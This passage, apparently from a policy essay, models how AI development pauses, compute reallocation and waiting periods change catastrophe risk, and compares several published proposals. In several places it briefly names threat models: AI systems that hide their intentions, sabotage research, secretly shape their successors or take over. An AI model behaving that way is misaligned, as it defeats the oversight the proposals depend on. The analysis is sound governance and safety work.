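The final model's hazard must fall 57-fold to come under the cap, which takes at least 17.2 months even if every chip is used for safety research. The lab has 30 months: 18 for the normal takeoff period and 12 of permitted delay. To meet the cap in that time, safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 57 per cent, as productive as Gan assumes. (The match with the 57-fold reduction is a coincidence.) This minimum rises to 72 per cent if the permitted delay is six months and falls to 41 per cent if it is two years.

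Meeting this minimum is not enough, because a lab that puts every chip into safety never builds the final model. Gan describes a policy that does work if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and builds nothing stronger. This produces 1.96 units of safety stock.
2. It then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled, this takes one eighth of the total instead of half.
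3. The other seven eighths go to safety research, which adds 2.78 units over the next 18 months.

The total of 4.74 units is exactly what the last step requires. That is more than the 4.05 units needed to run the final model safely, because advancing at full speed doubles the hazard. If productivity is between 57 and 69 per cent, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

Under this policy, customers receive no services from the lab for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of their value over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent if productivity is at the 69 per cent minimum, and to 2 per cent if it is as high as Gan assumes.

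Better evidence would greatly reduce the value that customers lose under the promises. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the assumed value, the lab could spend 7.5 months on safety research alone and then give 21 per cent of its compute to capability, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value, but still about half of the value in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent, which only just meets the cap.

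If half of all findings faded by the end of the takeoff period, productivity would have to be 7 per cent higher than assumed for the policy to work, so a regulator could not rely on the policy. A regulator would therefore gain more from measuring how much protection a month of research gives, and how long that protection lasts, than from a few extra months of permitted delay.

### Starting too late

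A pause can't undo danger that people have already faced. At full speed, the hazard from Gan's lab exceeds the cap from month 13.1 onwards. If the lab waits until month 14 to pause, it will already have broken its promise, although the pause would still lower the total risk. To keep the promise, the lab must hold the hazard under the cap before, during and after the pause.

These conditions can rule out early pauses as well as late ones. The next table shows the case where productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, again with a 12-month pause.

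| Cap on hazard, per month | Start dates that keep the promise | Best of these | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | None | – | – |
| 0.15 | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 32% |
| 0.30 | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 27% |
| 0.50 | Months 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 27% |

With a cap of 0.15, a pause that starts before month 13.5 fails because research is still weak and too much of it fades before the final models arrive. After month 15.8, the lab has exceeded the cap, so the regulator has a little over two months to start the pause. Under the strictest cap, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, almost three times the permitted delay.

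Regulators cannot measure the hazard directly, so in practice a pause would have to begin early enough to allow for error. Bostrom warns that people may conclude an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one when it matters. One critic answered that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but is unlikely now. Gan's scenario favours starting early, because pausing too soon loses a few percentage points at most, while pausing too late can raise the risk.

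### A pause that cannot end

Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that a temporary pause might become permanent. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for at least ten extra years, with no fixed end date. Some past moratoriums were temporary, while others led to lasting restrictions. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests broke down in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground with no end date. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant.

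Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause too, because companies would probably have to prove that a system is safe before restarting. If the main fear is that the system might hide its intentions, they may be unable to prove this for decades. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would build up, so a restart would look more frightening each year and governments would have more reason to extend the pause.

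He also thought a very long pause would need something close to a global police state. As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more and more people could train dangerous systems, and any country that broke the ban could become extremely rich. Eventually only worldwide surveillance could stop them, and the damage to institutions might outlast the pause.

Bostrom describes another way a pause could go on forever. When the launch date arrives, decision-makers may put it off, and do the same on every later date. This could happen even if each of them is perfectly consistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and by then others like them will have replaced them.

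Critics replied that countries would abandon a pause rather than accept a police state, so the pause would fail before it led to tyranny. Others pointed out that a moratorium can let safety research continue and allow particular systems once experts judge them safe. Barnett was arguing against an indefinite pause and said he was quite uncertain about a brief one.

The danger depends on who can end the pause. When one company or country stops alone, its lead runs out and competition forces it to resume, whether or not the systems are safe. Bostrom thinks this pressure would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. But in the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation between two rivals breaks down after about 19 months, which suggests that an international pause could also end too soon.

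The rules for a pause can reduce both dangers. Developers might be able to meet the conditions for restarting if they have to show that the remaining risk is below a stated level, instead of proving that there is none. An expiry date that only a new vote can extend guards against endless delay, but it could force a restart while a serious shortfall remains. Limiting the speed of development afterward would make an early restart less dangerous and governments less afraid to let the pause end.

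## Applying the steps to actual proposals

Published proposals range from a two-week wait at one company to a worldwide ban that could last for decades. They differ in what they stop, what they let build up, how much safety research they allow and whom they bind. These differences largely determine which requirement curves each proposal would help on.

### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute proposed that the labs use the time to agree on shared safety protocols and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act, but the leading labs did not pause.

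If they had stopped, companies would still have bought chips and improved their methods in smaller training runs, while safety researchers kept studying GPT-4. The letter called for new regulators but proposed no limit on the speed of development after the pause. Six months of research might have been enough on a flat curve with a small shortfall. On a rising curve, developers would have kept at most a few months of extra research, and the shortfall would have started growing again when the pause ended.

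### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for American law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and general pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the part that works like a pause. Under the clause Lifland quotes, a much stronger new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" during a waiting period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

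The wait only stops the company from using its new model for capabilities research. The company can keep buying chips, hiring researchers and training the next model with help from the previous one. Its safety researchers can use the new model from the first day, so for two or three months they have better tools than its capabilities researchers. However, someone has to enforce the boundary between safety and capabilities research.

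Each wait slows the research that leads to the next model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that if the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the end of the takeoff period by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence using the same group's model. The delay is short because research continues with the best model already cleared, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

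At the normal rate of safety research in Gan's scenario, 3.5 to 5 months would add 0.30 to 0.43 units to the safety stock. That would remove 26 to 35 per cent of the hazard at the final capability level, before counting the extra time developers spend with dangerous systems. This is a useful gain for a rule that imposes little burden, but it would not close a large shortfall.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time. The company has also put back its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.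 Lifland expects the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, to postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week delay sounds larger, but Lifland's model puts its effect on dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. (Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.)

The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The comparison is fair if the edge is close and nobody can see it. But if the safety effort required rises gradually and tests give some warning, even a small reduction in speed adds some safety.

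### The AI Futures Project's domestic options

The August paper from the AI Futures Project gives the US government four options, roughly in order of difficulty. The government would choose only one of the middle two.

The simplest proposal is "a temporary pause on improving frontier model capabilities, including those of internal models", which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. By the earlier estimate, developers lose nearly three months of safety research from such a pause if they can use their stored-up chips freely at the restart. But the Project intends the pause as a stopgap until other limits are ready, so those limits would act as the restart rules. The Project would also like to reserve some compute for safety research during the pause, but leaves this out of the proposal mainly because it would be hard to police.

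Under the second option, companies must use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. The Project would start the safety share at about 5 per cent, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the published work proved useful. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise an outside firm could use the customers' share to produce training material and sell it back to the companies.

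The Project assumes that the remaining 5 per cent goes to capability research and that spillovers from safety work are worth another 5. By Gan's formulas, capability research would then run at 45 per cent of its usual speed and safety research at 162 per cent, so each new capability level would come with about 3.6 times the usual amount of safety research. On a proportional curve, that would turn a moderate shortfall into a growing margin. But the advantage shrinks with time. If compute quadruples in a year and the shares stay fixed, capability research doubles in speed while safety research in Gan's model gets no faster, which reduces the multiple to about 1.8. The Project therefore proposes that the government measure capability regularly and adjust the shares.

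The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it was "trained at least 9 months ago". Amodei's waiting period is the same idea with a shorter lag. A lag would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor, and it would probably give the public access to new models before the labs' own researchers could use them. It would also have the most effect if AI speeds up research dramatically, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object.

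The last option is to limit risk itself, for example with a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", as judged by independent assessors. Three companies at that limit for a year would together create a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. The Project admits that this is an enormous risk, and points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It argues that the limit would let companies reduce risk in whatever way works best, for instance by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving or agreeing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. But it expects companies to press the assessors for lenient estimates. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule about compute.

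### Gan's comparison of the rules

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan tests rules like these in ten versions of the safety technology. The versions differ, for example, in whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve and whether the danger continues after the takeoff period. Gan adjusts each rule to each version and sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75 per cent in all of them.

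| Rule | Best result across the ten versions | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums | 71 points lower | 15 points lower |
| Pause with research compute moved to safety | 68 points lower | 21 points lower |
| Lag on research models | 36 points lower | 12 points higher |
| Monthly risk limit | 74 points lower | 24 points higher |

The risk limit has the best result in one version, where it almost eliminates the danger, and the worst in another, where it makes catastrophe almost certain. Compute minimums and the pause with safety research reduce the risk in every version, because they move compute to safety early, while the models are still fairly safe to run. Most of the delay from the lag and the risk limit comes near the end, when each month of waiting is dangerous.

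Gan finds that a late delay is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive with better models or more compute, or if the danger continues after takeoff. The AI Futures Project expected something similar in August. It criticised fixed compute shares for adding most of their time at low capability levels, and would prefer to have that time late in takeoff, when AI systems can help with alignment and governance. The choice between rules therefore depends partly on how much more safety research a team gets done when it receives a better model, which labs can measure.

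Compute rules and risk limits also differ in what they hold fixed. Under a rule that fixes compute shares, the development dates stay the same however well safety research goes and the risk varies, whereas a risk limit holds down the monthly hazard and lets the dates vary. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, development under the limit falls 25 months behind, about twice the delay a rival would allow. A government would probably abandon the limit before then, so the worst result in the table may overstate the harm, but the best result is also less secure than it appears there.

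The comparison assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard, which METR's review of Anthropic gives reason to doubt. Gan's main scenario also uses a lag of 21 months, chosen to use up a full year of delay. Shorter lags would raise or lower the risk by less.

Delaying late in development looks worse when a rival is racing to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that the risk limit and the lag can reduce the danger from the leading country's AI but still increase the danger to the world. Both slow the leader when it is already very capable, and the follower can then catch up, so that two countries run dangerous systems instead of one. Compute minimums spread the delay over the whole takeoff period and largely avoid this problem.

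By November, the Project's staff were proposing a version of the compute rules. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their compute, that auditors check the figures, and that the government then moves compute away from capability research. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid advance they expect once AI automates AI research, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

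Audited figures matter for the other proposals too. As Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company can break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Those limits include Amodei's waiting period, even though it does not mention compute.

### Two international agreements

The Project's longer-term proposal is Plan A, part of a scenario called *AI 2040*. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and AI research is open to view. Safety research continues throughout.

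Chips that nobody uses for capability research would pile up for years. The AI Futures Project warns that they could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so it included what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The agreement must also hold through a five-year pause, far longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example.

Plan A stops at a high capability level, which is where Bostrom and Gan disagree about the value of waiting. As a rough estimate from Gan's scenario, if safety research ran at its normal rate from 2029 to 2035 and added 6.2 units of stock, top-expert AI would then carry a hazard of about 0.006 a month. Keeping it in ordinary use for five years would create a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 3 per cent if both countries moved their research compute to safety. In return, researchers would get five years with extremely able assistants before anyone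 built something stronger. Gan's model ends at the level of top experts, so it can't be used to estimate how much those years would reduce later danger. If the hardest part of the requirement curve lies just above that level, as Cotton-Barratt suspects, the extra years could be very valuable.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025), also known as Plan S, proposes stopping much earlier, before AI can automate AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ operations (elementary calculations by chips). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Groups of more than 16 leading chips of the H100 type, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities.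 People could keep using existing AI.

The limit is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much training compute. But with better algorithms, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about seven months if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, or after about three years if it fell 1.6-fold a year, the slowest estimate. The agreement therefore also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the rules impossible to verify, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research. Because the agreement restricts software research as well as large training runs, much less capability would build up than under a ban on training alone. Safety researchers could study existing models, but they would need approval for any experiment that required a large training run and would have no stronger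 models to learn from.

The ban would last until the world could build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would give up some of the benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some of the powers involved could help authoritarian governments. They think the proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, though progress in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

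Both agreements can provide years of research, but the MIRI proposal stops AI development earlier than Plan A does. Plan A gives researchers better models to study and better assistants, but the world has to live with dangerous systems. The MIRI proposal keeps the world at a safer level and depends on researchers being able to solve the problem with the weaker models available then. Someone who thinks today's models already show the important failures should find the earlier stop more attractive.

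### How much slowing is enough

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of powerful AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He mentions international coordination, but his plan does not depend on it.

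Lifland answered for the AI Futures Project the next day that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate something like Plan A or the MIRI proposal. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

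Much of this disagreement concerns how much a year of research improves safety. Suppose Gan's lab, which faces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, pauses at the start of the takeoff period, moves its research compute to safety, and later follows its original path. Lowering the chance to 10 per cent requires a pause of 14.5 months if research is as productive as Gan assumes, 30.5 months if it is half as productive, and 69 months if it is a quarter as productive. Nobody has measured this productivity, and a fourfold difference in it is enough to change the required pause from "a year or two" to "many years".

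The length of the pause also depends on the target. Lowering the chance to 2 per cent takes 28 months at Gan's productivity. At half that productivity, no pause at that point would be long enough, because running the first model while waiting would eventually create more than a 2 per cent risk on its own. Making the chance "very small" would then require something besides waiting, such as shutting the model down during the pause or building a different kind of system.

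In terms of the curves, lower productivity means that each capability level requires more years of work. Amodei's position fits a curve that is flat or rises gently enough for a modest slowdown to keep up. Lifland's fits a steep curve, or a high one of almost any shape. How much China matters also depends on how many years of research are needed. If one year is enough, the American lead might just cover it, and Amodei and Lifland could support the same domestic law. If six years are needed, no domestic law can provide them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and an agreement with China that left out other countries perhaps two years.

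Even if everyone agreed on the curve, they would still disagree about how the Chinese government would respond to a pause. Lifland thinks a unilateral pause could bring China into negotiations, while Amodei thinks pausing risks letting China take the lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei as arguing that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The bills Amodei supports include one on chip security. If these measures worked, they would lengthen the time available for any of the domestic options.

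The two also disagree about what the law should limit. Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland prefers caps on research compute. In principle, Amodei's rule is better suited to an uncertain requirement curve because it stops development only when safety falls short. In August the Project itself called a risk limit the ideal system, though one that needed more preparation, and it has since argued against starting with such rules. The dispute depends on whether anyone can measure the margin well enough to act on it.

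### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves (AIAIAI.FYI (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, summarising a report by Axios). In September Sacks had argued for product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of a system of government approval (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

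The charge could be right about the plan's effects even if the safety case for it is sound, because outside evaluators and repeated risk assessments cost a small company more, relative to its income, than a large one. But Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would not let companies use compliance as a defence when they cause harm. A company trying to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that liability should stay in force but is not enough by itself.

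Liability also has a limit whatever the politics, because it works by making the next company more careful after the damage is done. That may work well for fraud, accidents and most cyberattacks. But no court would be left to award damages after an AI takeover, and the AI Futures Project argues that judging risk afterwards is no use when a single failure is irreversible.

Sacks also raises an objection that does concern the requirement curve. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI are "becoming a panic". If the requirement is low at every capability level, developers already have a margin and none of these proposals is worth adopting. Evidence could settle whether the requirement is that low, whereas proof that Anthropic would profit from the rules would not change the size of the shortfall.

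### The proposals on three curves

The table assumes that developers begin with a shortfall and obey the rules. On a flat curve, a proposal must provide enough research to finish the safety work. On the other curves, something must also keep the shortfall from reopening.

| Proposal | Flat | Proportional | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, 2023 | Enough for a small shortfall | Shortfall grows again after the restart | Same, but sooner |
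| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Adds about 3.5 to 5 months of research by the end of takeoff | Holds only if research already almost keeps up | Helps if the agency keeps lengthening the wait |
| Customers-only pause | Helps slowly, since safety research runs at about half speed | Can backfire unless other limits follow | Likely to backfire unless other limits follow |
| Compute minimums | Helps, and can end when the work is done | Can build a margin if the government adjusts for growing compute | Shares for capability must keep shrinking, and a rival limits the time |
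| Nine-month lag on research models | Helps if the work is nearly finished | Uncertain, because the delay comes late | Slows the steep part most, but with dangerous models in use |
| Monthly risk limit | Little delay once the work is done | Keeps pace with the curve if assessors can measure risk | Delay may exceed the lead over a rival |
| Plan A | Probably more than enough | Large margin by 2040, which later speed limits must protect | Helps if top-expert AI makes safety research much faster and limits continue after 2040 |
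| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Works if researchers can find the solution with existing models | Margin grows for as long as the ban holds | Can wait for a large margin, but needs decades of enforcement and progress without newer models |
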